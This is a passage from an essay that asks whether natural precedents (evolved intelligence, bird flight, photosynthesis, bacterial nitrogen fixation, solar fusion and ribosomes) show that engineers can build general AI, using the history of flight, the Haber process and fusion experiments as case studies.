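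The first organisms to acquire an ability can also stop others from evolving it, by taking over the available space and food or by changing the planet. Photosynthesis, for instance, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

In a reply called *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson accepts that each step might have waited for the right conditions, but objects that this leaves the overall pattern unexplained. The gaps between the major steps are roughly equal to one another and to the time the Earth will remain habitable. He thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He also asks why we see no sign of other civilisations if nothing on the path to intelligence is unlikely.

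Watson takes a middle position by adding delays to the model. If the planet needs a total time Δ to adjust after the earlier steps, the last step happens on average at

⟨tₙ⟩ = (n tₕ + Δ) / (n + 1)

The model without delays fits best with four hard steps, assuming a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and the arrival of humans after 4.56 billion. If the delays total 1.5 billion years, the best fit is about 2.7 steps. Watson suggests two hard steps in the distant past, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and complex cells, followed by the origin of humans.

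Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They and Watson agree that telescopes could help decide the matter. If there were no hard steps, many Earth-like planets of the right age should have oxygen-rich atmospheres, whereas Watson expects almost none of them to.

Much of this dispute has little bearing on AI, because steps such as photosynthesis aren't needed to build a computer. The step that matters most is the origin of humans. Watson considers it unlikely because he sees no basic reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt that it was so unlikely, pointing out that other animals have tool use, social learning and other ingredients of human intelligence, and that several human-like species may have evolved before ours was the only one left. The evidence doesn't settle which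 view is right.

### What luck leaves untouched

Selection effects most weaken claim 4, that people can build AGI with resources they could gather. If evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, its success on Earth gives engineers no reason to expect a similar search to work. The intelligence of octopuses and crows makes it less likely that the whole path was that hard, but it doesn't rule out a very unlikely step before the first nervous systems or beyond the intelligence of the cleverest animals.

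Claim 1, that some physical system has general intelligence, is true however unlikely intelligence was to evolve, just as one winner shows that a lottery can be won even if a billion other people lost. Claim 2, that an artificial system could have general intelligence, also holds whatever the odds were, because an exact copy of a brain would work as well as the original. Whether digital computers could have general intelligence too depends on physics and on what brains do, not on the number of planets where evolution failed to produce it.

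Hard Intelligence, if true, weakens only those arguments for claim 4 that depend on searching for a design. An engineer who started from nothing might never find a workable one, but engineers can study more than eight billion working human brains. Someone who managed to emulate a brain would have a workable design without needing the luck that evolution had.

Engineers' results are also free of this bias. People had to evolve before anyone could ask how hard intelligence is to produce, but our existence doesn't depend on anyone having built a chess program or a language model. If such machines had been impossibly difficult to make, we would still be here and would have seen the attempts fail.

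## What does the history of flight show?

In 1976, Hans Moravec compared AI with flying. He wrote that birds, bats and insects had shown flight was possible before people mastered it, and that intelligent animals likewise show intelligent machines are possible. He thought their example should make engineers very confident of succeeding. Many people have since repeated the comparison, but it oversimplifies the history. People who thought aircraft were impossible also knew that birds could fly, and some cited birds as evidence for their view.

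### Sceptics who knew about birds

The geologist Joseph Le Conte published the boldest argument of this kind in 1888. In outline:

1. No flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds (23 kilograms), although nature has had every opportunity to produce a heavier one.
2. An animal's body is a more effective machine, for its weight, than anything people can hope to build.
3. So no flying machine can weigh much more than fifty pounds.
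4. A machine with an engine, fuel and someone to run it must weigh at least three or four hundred pounds.
5. So such a machine is physically impossible.

Fifteen years later, a machine of more than seven hundred pounds flew. Le Conte was wrong about how heavy a flying animal can be, since palaeontologists have found an extinct bird that probably weighed about 70 kilograms and pterosaurs that may have weighed more than 200. His worse mistake was step 2, which treated muscle as the best possible engine.

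The astronomer Simon Newcomb was more careful. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he predicted that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He returned to the subject in an October 1903 article, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He began with a fair statement of the argument from birds, which is that people who have run telegraph wires around the earth can surely learn to do what a little bird does without thinking. He replied that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", because a bird is a complete flying machine with its own brain, while an aircraft also has to carry a man, who weighs more than any bird that flies.

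Newcomb was right that birds don't settle whether a machine can carry a passenger. But he also thought he had shown that nobody could build a practical aircraft from known materials, machines and forces. "We want a great discovery, not a great invention," he wrote. His examples of such a discovery were a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and a way of reversing gravity.

In October 1903, after a flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on its first trial, the New York Times published an editorial titled *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve into a good flyer, and one with no wings ten thousand. He thought a machine would take longer because, unlike a living thing, it cannot help the process along by trying to fly. He concluded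 that mathematicians and mechanics might succeed in one million to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial appeared on 9 October.

Other people had confidently drawn the opposite conclusion from birds. Mather (1885) admitted in *Flying-Machines* that the attempts so far were "far from encouraging", but concluded that birds completely refute anyone who calls a successful flying machine impossible.

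### What happens when a bird is twice as big

Newcomb's main argument was about size. Suppose an inventor has a small machine that flies, and builds a copy with every part twice as long, wide and thick. The copy weighs eight times as much, but its wings have only four times the area.

To see what follows, we need the formula for the lift on a wing:

L = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is air density, v is speed, S is wing area, and C is a number that depends on the wings' shape and angle. In level flight, lift equals weight. The larger machine needs eight times the lift from four times the area, so v² has to double and the machine has to fly about 1.4 times as fast. If the shape and angle stay the same, drag (air resistance) is proportional to lift, so it is also eight times as great. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so the larger machine needs 8 × 1.4, or about 11, times the power.

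| | Original | Twice as long | Four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Wing area | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Speed needed to fly | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Power needed | 1 | 11 | 128 |
| Power needed per kilogram | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

The Wrights had met this problem as children. Wright and Wright (1908), in *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane*, recall that they built bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter, and were astonished that the bigger ones flew less well. (They say that doubling the size takes eight times the power, which allows for the extra weight but not for the extra speed.)

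So Newcomb was right that size is a handicap, and it probably explains why the largest birds have such trouble taking off. But he didn't work out how large the handicap was, and the power needed per kilogram, in the last row of the table, grows slowly with size. If an engine gives twice as much power per kilogram as a bird's muscles, a machine shaped like the bird can be four times as long and 64 times as heavy. Muscle has presumably changed little in millions of years, while engineers were improving their engines every few years. The Wrights' engine of 1903 gave roughly 110 watts per kilogram, about as much as a bird's flight muscles, and a modern turboprop gives several thousand.

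Designers could also change the shape. Newcomb accepted this when Alexander Graham Bell raised it, and said his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". The Wrights' machine was not an enlarged bird. In 1904, Chanute quoted its figures in the letter *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*: about 339 kilograms, with 47.3 square metres of wing and a 12-horsepower motor. That is 0.68 square feet of wing per pound. In a table that Mather printed, a vulture has 0.82 square feet per pound and an Australian crane only 0.41. An 8-kilogram vulture enlarged to weigh 339 kilograms would be about 3.5 times as long and have only about 0.23 square feet per pound. The Wrights could build three times as much wing as that because they used light wood and cloth, and the extra wing let them fly much more slowly than a giant vulture would have to.

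Doubling a machine's dimensions also doubles the stress on each part, since eight times the weight rests on four times the cross-section. Octave Chanute, who had built railway bridges before he took up gliders, dealt with this by bracing one wing above another like the two sides of a bridge. The Wrights adopted his system. None of this required the kind of great discovery Newcomb was waiting for.

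### Giving up flapping

A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward. In 1799 the English landowner George Cayley sketched a craft that separated these two jobs, with a fixed wing for lift and paddles for thrust. He later built gliders, and in 1853 one carried a man, probably a servant, across a small valley in Yorkshire. William Henson designed a steam-powered aircraft on the same principle in 1842, with propellers in place of the paddles. Most aeroplanes still use fixed wings for lift and a separate source of thrust.

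Mather knew of Henson's design but didn't think much of it. He argued, with good reason, against copying birds, since a ship's propeller is better than any fish's tail and nobody would build a steam-powered road wagon by imitating a horse. But he thought a proper flying machine should be able to lift itself straight off the ground, and calculated that a 600-pound machine would need at least 18 horsepower to do so. He dismissed machines that first had to pick up speed by rolling along the ground or down a hill. Airliners all take off by rolling along the ground. Mather was right that people would fly and that they shouldn't flap, but birds had convinced him only that the problem had a solution, and he rejected the design that succeeded.

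Some people did learn useful things from birds. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the lift of curved surfaces like birds' wings and published a book about bird flight in 1889. He then made around two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. Chanute wrote in *Aeroplanes* (1893) that Lilienthal was working on perhaps the most important problem, keeping one's balance in the air. The Wrights took up flying after reading about Lilienthal's death.

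They also watched birds, though Orville Wright later compared this to learning a trick from a magician. The trick is hard to work out by watching, but once you know how it works, you can see the magician doing it. The brothers steered by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a greater angle than the other, which is similar to what soaring birds do with their wingtips.

People eventually learned to fly by flapping wings too, but it took much longer. In August 2010, Todd Reichert of the University of Toronto pedalled Snowbird, an aircraft with flapping 32-metre wings, and kept it in level flight for 19.3 seconds after a car had towed it into the air. This was 107 years after the Wrights' first flight and 31 years after a cyclist pedalled a propeller-driven aircraft across the English Channel. Engineers matched the function of a bird's wing long before anyone built a crewed aircraft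 that roughly emulated its mechanism.

### What the Wrights had to find out

Wright and Wright describe two schools of experimenters. One, which included Langley and the inventor Hiram Maxim, concentrated on engines. The other, which included Lilienthal and Chanute, concentrated on gliding. The brothers joined the gliding school, partly because they thought it wasteful to mount expensive machinery "on wings which no one knew how to manage".

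The Wrights' first surprise was that the published science was wrong. In 1901 they built a glider with 308 square feet of wing, a size nobody had considered safe, and it produced far less lift than they had calculated. They came to suspect the standard tables of air pressure, and found that authorities differed by fifty per cent on even the simplest measurement, the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat square foot. The table Mather printed in 1885, which he said experimenters had verified "time and again", implies a force of about 0.0049 pounds. The Wrights settled on about 0.0033, so a designer who trusted Mather's table would have expected about fifty per cent more lift than he got.

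The brothers then made their own measurements. They built two testing machines and tried nearly fifty wing surfaces, at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2½ degrees. In September and October 1902 they made nearly a thousand glides with a new glider based on the results. They expected propellers to be easy to design, because ships had used them for a century, but found that marine engineers had only rules of thumb. After months of argument they worked out a theory of their own. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed.

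On 17 December 1903, the Wright brothers made four flights at Kill Devil Hill in North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet against a twenty-mile-an-hour wind. A gust then overturned the machine and wrecked it. The brothers could not turn reliably until September 1905. Kelly (1955) reports in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* that Wilbur flew 24 miles the following month in just over 38 minutes.

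Kelly says hardly any newspapers covered the flights, even though the brothers were flying over a cow pasture beside a railway. He partly blames Newcomb and other scientists who had said flight was impossible. Passengers who had seen the machine from the tram used to visit the Dayton Daily News to ask why it had printed nothing. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. The editor was behaving like a forecaster who starts from a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

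### What makes an analogy a good argument?

The philosopher Mary Hesse gave an influential account of analogical reasoning in the 1960s. The familiar case and the unfamiliar one can be set out in two columns, with similar items side by side. Connections within each case, such as causes and effects, run down its column. To argue by analogy is to infer from some matching items that a further item matches too. Hesse held that this is reasonable only if, in the familiar case, the matching items have some causal connection to the further one, and if the known differences between the cases don't break that connection.

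A drug that lowers blood pressure in rats may also lower it in people, because the drug works by relaxing blood vessels, and rats and people have similar ones. Both species also have facial hair, but that similarity doesn't support the inference, because facial hair has no effect on blood pressure.

Paul Bartha developed a related account in 2010. He asks anyone arguing by analogy to state the connection in the familiar case and give some reason to think the same connection could hold in the other.

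Moravec's comparison does badly on this test if the only similarity between flight and intelligence is that animals had both before machines did. Birds contributed to the Wrights' success only by inspiring people and providing a few hints. If no animal had flown, the formula for lift would have been the same, and a 12-horsepower engine would have lifted the same wings. Used this way, the comparison only restates the existence proof.

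For the analogy to show more, flight and intelligence must share a feature that helps explain why people managed to fly. One candidate is that flight depends on a simple principle (push enough air downwards) that many mechanisms can exploit. If intelligence also depends on a simple principle, such as learning to predict, engineers may have many ways to reach it. But people disagree about whether it does, and the history of flight can't settle that. A second candidate is that one measurable resource held inventors back, and that this resource was growing.

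### Was it the engine?

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, defended the second candidate. He is a forecaster, and was writing about "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who says that inventors will fly a few years after their engines give as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles do. The optimist's counterpart today says that AI will reach human level soon after engineers can train a neural network as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime. (Whether such milestones can supply dates is a separate matter.)

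Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the crucial quantity before looking at any data. His research assistant then collected figures for historical engines and plotted them against time. The graph shows that steam and petrol engines improved over the decades and reached the level of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo concluded that the brothers' insights determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

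The guess was a good one, though the data are patchy. He couldn't find figures for many engines, most of the steam points give the weight of a whole locomotive, and the line for birds comes from one species. The machines themselves make a more awkward comparison:

| Machine | Weight in pounds | Horsepower | Pounds per horsepower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stringfellow's model, 1868 | 12 | ⅓ | 36 | Refused to rise |
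| Maxim's steam aircraft, 1894 | 8,000 | 360 | 22 | Lifted off its rails and crashed |
| Langley's aircraft, 1903 | 750 | 52 | 14 | Fell into the river twice |
| The Wrights' aircraft, 1903 | 746 | 12 | 62 | Flew |

The Wrights' machine, the only one that flew, had the least power for its weight. Langley's weighed about the same and had more than four times the power, but its structure was too weak and nobody had learned to control it. The Wrights needed less power because they had better wings and propellers, so knowledge had lowered the amount of power that flight required.

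This doesn't refute Kokotajlo, whose claim was about the decade. Three of these machines appeared within ten years of one another. Even the Wrights would probably have failed with the engines of 1850, and a much cruder design would probably have flown with those of 1920. But power was only one of the things inventors lacked.

The others are easy to overlook, as Kokotajlo's own illustration shows. To show that enough power reduces the need for insight, he described a simple craft with very strong engines, rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, and he conceded the mistake. In 1908 the Wrights had described a similar mistake by some of their predecessors, who put the weight far below the wings and expected it to hang still, but it swung like a pendulum.

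### Would the brain look any different?

Kokotajlo's main argument doesn't depend on the graph. He was objecting to the common view that human-level AI is far away because the brain has some important feature that evolution took ages to produce and nobody knows how to give to a machine. People say this about the brain's efficient learning, its low energy use, and its complexity and mysteriousness.

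He thinks human brains would look exactly as they do now even if AI were easy and required only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would never fit through the birth canal, so evolution would have found clever ways to do more with a smaller one. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances, so evolution would have supplied instincts to reduce the need for learning. Evolution tests millions of individuals anyway, so it can easily produce complicated improvements. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to make people want to eat and have children, rather than to make them intelligent.

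The reasoning is Bayesian. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the first is true. If there is a 99% chance that we would find the brain complicated and mysterious when AI is hard, and a 98% chance when AI is easy, then finding it so raises the odds that AI is hard by about 1% (0.99/0.98 ≈ 1.01).

The argument is persuasive, but it implies that the brain's complexity is not evidence that AI is easy or that it is hard. It also applies only to facts about brains. If engineers try for decades to do without some feature of the brain and keep failing, their failures are evidence that the feature matters, because we would expect fewer failures if it didn't.

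Kokotajlo says a critic would instead have to show that AI needs the feature and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. He thinks someone could make a decent case of this kind about learning from little data. But he suspects that someone in 1895 could have made equally plausible cases about energy efficiency and control in the air. It turned out that aircraft didn't need a bird's efficiency and that controlling them wasn't so difficult.

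One reader thought that progress had already overtaken the point about data, too. Later in 2021, the program EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games at roughly human level after about two hours' practice at each. That is impressive, but a video game is much simpler than the real world, and language models are still trained on far more text than any person could read.

Another reader objected that animals evolved flight at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas only one species has human-level intelligence. This is a good reason to think flight is the easier problem. It weakens the comparison between brains and birds, but it doesn't affect the argument about what an easy-to-imitate brain would look like.

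### How efficient are aircraft?

Kokotajlo says that aircraft never needed anywhere near the energy efficiency of birds, and refers to a comparison by the research group AI Impacts, which looked at how much energy various aircraft and animals use to fly. He is right about the first aircraft. Later ones are closer than one might expect. The following are rough estimates of the energy each flyer uses to move one kilogram of its own weight, including anything it carries, by one kilometre:

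| Flyer | Kilojoules per kilogram per kilometre |
|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 0.3 |
| Boeing 747 | 1.6 |
| Bar-tailed godwit | 2.5 |
| The Wrights' aircraft, 1903 | 13 |

The estimate for the godwit, a wading bird that migrates from Alaska to New Zealand without stopping, assumes that it burns about 250 grams of fat over 11,000 kilometres. The estimate for the 747 assumes that it burns 12 kilograms of fuel per kilometre at an average weight of 330 tonnes. The Wrights' machine flew even though it was about five times worse than the godwit by this measure. Seventy years later, engineers had overtaken the godwit, but they still haven't overtaken the albatross, which hardly flaps and takes most of its energy from the wind.

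If AI develops as flight did, the first machines to match human thinking might use far more energy than the brain's 20 watts, and engineers could improve them afterwards. But inefficient machines are practical only if someone can supply the energy they need. An aircraft that used a thousand times as much energy for its weight as a godwit would burn a tenth of its weight in fuel in less than two kilometres.

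### How alike are the two problems?

There are other differences that bear on whether engineers should expect the same success:

| | Flight | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| How success is judged | Mostly by watching | No agreed test |
| Theory | A formula for lift, with numbers to measure | No accepted theory |
| What was growing | Engine power for a given weight | Computing power and data |
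| Partial successes on the way | Balloons, models and gliders | Chess programs, language models |

The first difference is real but easy to exaggerate. The Wright brothers carefully defined their achievement: their machine had raised itself by its own power, carried a man, flown level without losing speed and landed undamaged. The Smithsonian nevertheless insisted until 1942 that Langley's aircraft had been the first one "capable" of flight. But by 1908 anyone who doubted that people could fly could go and watch a flight, while nobody can settle in the same way whether GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

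The second and more important difference is that the Wrights had a better measure of progress. They had no good theory of why wings produce lift, since the mathematics that explains it was only then being developed in Germany and Russia. But they knew which quantity they wanted to increase and could measure it in an afternoon with a fan and a balance. Wings that did well in these tests also did well in flight. AI developers can measure how well a model predicts text, among other things, and models that predict better have usually been more capable. But this connection is looser than the one between the Wrights' tests and flight, and developers have no measure of how far they still have to go.

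### An example chosen afterwards

People use flight as the precedent for AI because flight worked. In 1901 it was one unsolved problem among many, and Newcomb compared it with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had worked on for more than two thousand years before one of them proved it impossible. He also mentioned a party that Congress had recently sent to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. One of the Wrights' neighbours compared flight with perpetual motion. These comparisons look silly now, but nobody could have known in 1901 that flight would succeed as the telephone had, rather than fail like the rainmakers.

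Anyone who searches a century of engineering for a natural feat that people once thought impossible and later matched will find a success, even if most such attempts had failed. Kokotajlo recognises this problem. He calls birds and planes weak evidence and says he would like to see a proper study of other attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature. One of his readers suggested starting with the stars, which show that nuclear fusion can release energy for billions of years. Engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s.

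## How have engineers fared in matching other things that nature does?

Plants live on sunlight, soil bacteria make fertiliser out of air, the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, and every living cell contains machinery that builds molecules to order. People now make fertiliser from air on an enormous scale and collect sunlight better than any leaf, but despite trying, nobody has built a fusion power station or a general-purpose machine for making molecules.

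### Leaves and solar panels

In 1912 the Italian chemist Giacomo Ciamician told a congress in New York that industry would one day master the "guarded secret of the plants". He imagined glass tubes across deserts that would make fuel from sunlight. Leaves had already shown that ordinary daylight has enough energy for this and that water and carbon dioxide are sufficient raw materials.

In 1954 Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson at Bell Laboratories made the first practical device, a silicon cell that converted about 6% of the sunlight falling on it into electricity rather than fuel. Light knocks electrons loose in the cell, and an electric field inside the crystal drives them out through a wire. The design drew mostly on transistor research and not at all on the study of leaves.

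Comparing a solar panel's rating with a plant's harvest can be unfair, because the rating is the electricity the panel produces in strong sun, while the harvest is the energy left after the plant has fed itself and lived through a whole season. In *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, Blankenship, Tiede, Barber and colleagues (2011) made the comparison fairer by imagining panels that use their electricity to split water, so that both methods produce a stored fuel. The last column of the table is based on the average sunlight at the Earth's surface over the year, about 170 watts per square metre.

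| | Share of a year's sunlight | Average watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Crops | 1% at most | 1.7 |
| Microalgae in tanks | 3% | 5 |
| Silicon panels, as electricity | 17% | 29 |
| Silicon panels, as hydrogen | 10 to 11% | 18 |

By 2011, solar panels were already about ten times as good as crops at making fuel and seventeen times as good at collecting energy. Ordinary panels have improved since then and now convert more than 20% of the energy in strong sunlight into electricity.

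Plants store solar energy inefficiently, for reasons that have little to do with the limits of physics. They use only about half of the energy in sunlight, because their pigments absorb little outside the visible range. Photosynthesis also needs two light-absorbing systems in series, which compete for the same colours, and this cuts its efficiency nearly in half. Blankenship and colleagues suggest that some of the waste comes from "legacy biochemistry" that the first photosynthetic organisms inherited from ancestors that didn't use light. Natural selection also favours the plants that leave the most descendants, which aren't necessarily the ones that store the most energy. Joseph Le Conte's reasoning that no machine could do better than muscle would have been badly wrong if applied to leaves.

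Yet a panel can't do most of what a leaf does. It can't grow from a seed or copy itself. It can't repair itself either, whereas a leaf in bright sun may replace one of its most easily damaged proteins every half hour or so. Blankenship and colleagues add that no solar device can turn carbon dioxide into as wide a range of complex compounds as a leaf can. A tree also stores its energy as wood, which keeps for decades. Batteries can now store solar electricity overnight fairly cheaply, but not from summer to winter.

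The people who have come closest to Ciamician's idea used a living organism for the hardest step. In 2016, Daniel Nocera, Pamela Silver and their colleagues at Harvard combined a device that splits water with bacteria that had evolved to make biomass from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. They calculated that, with a good solar panel, the system would store about 10% of the energy in sunlight as biomass.

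Whether engineers have matched photosynthesis therefore depends on how one describes its function. They learned long ago to get useful energy from sunlight, but they have not built a device that maintains itself and makes cheap, storable fuel from air and water.

### Fertiliser from air

Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen. All plants need nitrogen, but they can't take it from the air themselves because its atoms are bound in very stable pairs. In 1886 the German agricultural chemist Hermann Hellriegel reported that peas and their relatives get nitrogen from the air with the help of microbes in their roots. The microbes use an enzyme called nitrogenase to turn nitrogen into ammonia at soil temperature and ordinary pressure.

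In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world's wheat supply would fall short within decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from air. He expected Chile's deposits of natural nitrate to run out.

One early method instead copied lightning, which makes small amounts of nitrogen compounds. In 1903 the Norwegians Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde began making them with an electric arc, and their factory opened in 1905. The method worked, but it used so much electricity that it was practical only beside cheap hydroelectric power, and a better process later replaced it.

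Fritz Haber found that process by combining nitrogen directly with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen can run in both directions. At room temperature the balance favours ammonia, but the gases react far too slowly to be useful. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks more of the ammonia apart. Haber used a catalyst so that the reaction needed less heat, and high pressure, which favours ammonia because four molecules of gas become two. At 450 °C, ammonia can make up only about 2% of the mixture at 10 atmospheres, but about 16% at 100 atmospheres and 36% at 300.

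Haber demonstrated the method to the chemical company BASF in July 1909. Carl Bosch then had to scale the tabletop apparatus up to a factory. His colleague Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of tests to find a cheap catalyst, and the first large reactors burst after a few days because hot hydrogen weakened the steel. The factory at Oppau opened in September 1913, 27 years after Hellriegel's report. Modern plants still run at about 400 to 500 °C and 100 to 250 atmospheres. Perhaps half of the world's people eat food grown with the ammonia these plants make.

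It is tempting to think that the bacteria have the more efficient method, since they need no furnace. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. For each molecule of ammonia, nitrogenase uses about eight molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and enough electrons to make two molecules of hydrogen. ATP supplies roughly 50 kilojoules per mole and hydrogen about 240, so a mole of ammonia (17 grams) costs a bacterium

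8 × 50 + 2 × 240 = 880 kilojoules

A good modern factory uses about 28 gigajoules of natural gas per tonne of ammonia, or 480 kilojoules per mole. The bacteria avoid high heat and pressure by using almost twice as much energy. Their enzyme is also slow, making only a few molecules of ammonia per second, and oxygen destroys it. Pea plants have to protect it by keeping free oxygen scarce with a red protein much like the one in blood.

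Chemists have nevertheless kept looking for a mild process, because small, low-temperature factories could run on solar power near the fields. In 2003 Dmitry Yandulov and Richard Schrock made ammonia at room temperature and pressure with a molybdenum compound, but each molybdenum atom produced fewer than eight molecules before the catalyst stopped working. By 2019 Yoshiaki Nishibayashi's group in Tokyo had raised this to more than four thousand, though their method uses up an expensive samarium compound. Other groups pass a current through a solution containing lithium. One reported in 2023 that 61% of the current went into making ammonia at ordinary pressure, but the method needs a high voltage and therefore wastes a lot of energy.

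These were all laboratory results, and in 2026 nearly all nitrogen fertiliser still comes from factories that use high heat and pressure. A Japanese company, Tsubame BHB, has developed a catalyst that works at lower pressure but still needs temperatures of several hundred degrees. The American company Pivot Bio sells farmers gene-edited soil bacteria that supply part of a maize crop's nitrogen. Engineers matched nitrogenase's function in 27 years, but after 140 years they still have no industrial process that works the way it does.

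### The Sun and the reactor

In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that the Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium, and hoped that people might one day control the same source of energy. The Sun proves that fusion can release energy for billions of years, but the way it does this would be useless in a power station.

For its size, the Sun produces surprisingly little power. Kirk (2015), in *Nuclear Fusion*, gives a figure of 30 watts per cubic metre, which is about the average for the core. Models put it at about 280 at the very centre. A sleeping person gives off more heat than that, volume for volume. Suppose a power station needs 3 gigawatts of heat to generate 1 gigawatt of electricity. If it used matter like that at the centre of the Sun, it would need

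3,000,000,000 W ÷ 280 W/m³ ≈ 11 million cubic metres

That is a cube 220 metres on each side. It would weigh about 1.6 billion tonnes, and its walls would have to withstand a pressure of about 260 billion atmospheres.

The Sun's own gravity holds it together, so it needs no walls. Its size also keeps the heat in, since energy released at the centre takes roughly a hundred thousand years to reach the surface. A small piece of the Sun would fly apart and stop fusing. In a reactor a few metres across, the hot fuel is always close to a wall and loses heat quickly.

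Engineers therefore need far more power from each cubic metre. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) uses examples of 0.1 to 10 megawatts per cubic metre, about 360 to 36,000 times the figure for the Sun's centre. To reach such values, most designs use a different fuel. The Sun starts with ordinary hydrogen nuclei, and Kirk says that each one takes a billion years, on average, to fuse. Reactors would use deuterium and tritium, two heavier forms of hydrogen, which can fuse about 10²⁵ times as readily. But they do this best at around 100 million degrees, several times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

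The fuel also has to stay hot and dense for long enough. Kirk gives the condition as

n × T × τ > 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³

Here n is the number of fuel particles per cubic metre, T is the temperature in keV (1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees), and τ is roughly how long the fuel holds its heat. A reactor that uses magnets to hold 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre at 10 keV must keep the heat in for at least 3 seconds. Laser reactors instead squeeze a fuel pellet so hard that it burns before it can fly apart.

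The Sun is weak evidence that a small fusion reactor can work, because a reactor uses a different fuel at a different temperature and must confine it differently. The hydrogen bomb, first tested in 1952, is stronger evidence. People built it, it fits inside an aircraft, and it fuses the heavier forms of hydrogen. But it needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so it didn't show that people could control the release of energy.

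On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California ran the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its lasers had delivered to the target. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* reports that the laser shot released 3.15 megajoules from a tiny pellet. In the next table, "gain" means the fusion energy released divided by the energy the lasers or other heating systems delivered. The figures come from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, and a 2026 report by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the facility. JET was a magnetic fusion machine in England.

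| Date | Machine | Megajoules released | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | National Ignition Facility | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | JET | 69 | 0.37 |
| February 2024 | National Ignition Facility | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | National Ignition Facility | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The last figure was still the laboratory's record in March 2026. An upgrade could eventually allow shots of more than 30 megajoules.

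The gains for the laser shots count only the light that reached the target. According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity for the 2022 shot. If a power station turned 40% of the heat from the 8.6-megajoule shot into electricity, it would produce about 3.4 megajoules, less than a hundredth of what the lasers used in 2022. The comparison is a little unfair because the facility is mainly for nuclear weapons research, and its designers had no reason to make the lasers efficient.

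By September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility used, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026), although start-ups had raised a record $3.8 billion in eight months. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a magnetic machine designed for a gain above 10. In August, Shankland (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start running "in coming months". The company has also published designs for a power station, and Gibney (2026) reports in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* that several firms promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. Some researchers told her they want to see results from a working reactor first.

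Helion Energy once said that its prototype might produce net electricity as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had since reduced this goal to producing some electricity from fusion, and had removed from its website a forecast that its first power station would supply electricity by 2028. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told reporters he is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s, but he expects commercial reactors only around the middle of the century. The problems TechSpot lists include finding materials that can survive the radiation and obtaining tritium, which is so rare that power stations would have to make their own.

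### Drexler, Smalley and the ribosome

Cells build proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines about 20 to 30 nanometres across. A ribosome reads a strand of genetic code and joins small molecules called amino acids in the order the code specifies. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could build on this example. In outline:

1. Ribosomes are machines that follow instructions to build molecules.
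2. So programmable machines of this kind are possible.
3. Engineers can learn to design new proteins, and use them as the parts of their first molecular machines.
4. Those machines can build better ones from tougher materials.
5. The better machines could put together almost any stable arrangement of atoms.

Drexler later called such machines "assemblers". Zyvex Labs, a company that works on manufacturing with atomic precision, also cites life as "empirical proof" that molecular machines can function. The ribosome establishes the first two steps but not the last, because it makes only chains of amino acids.

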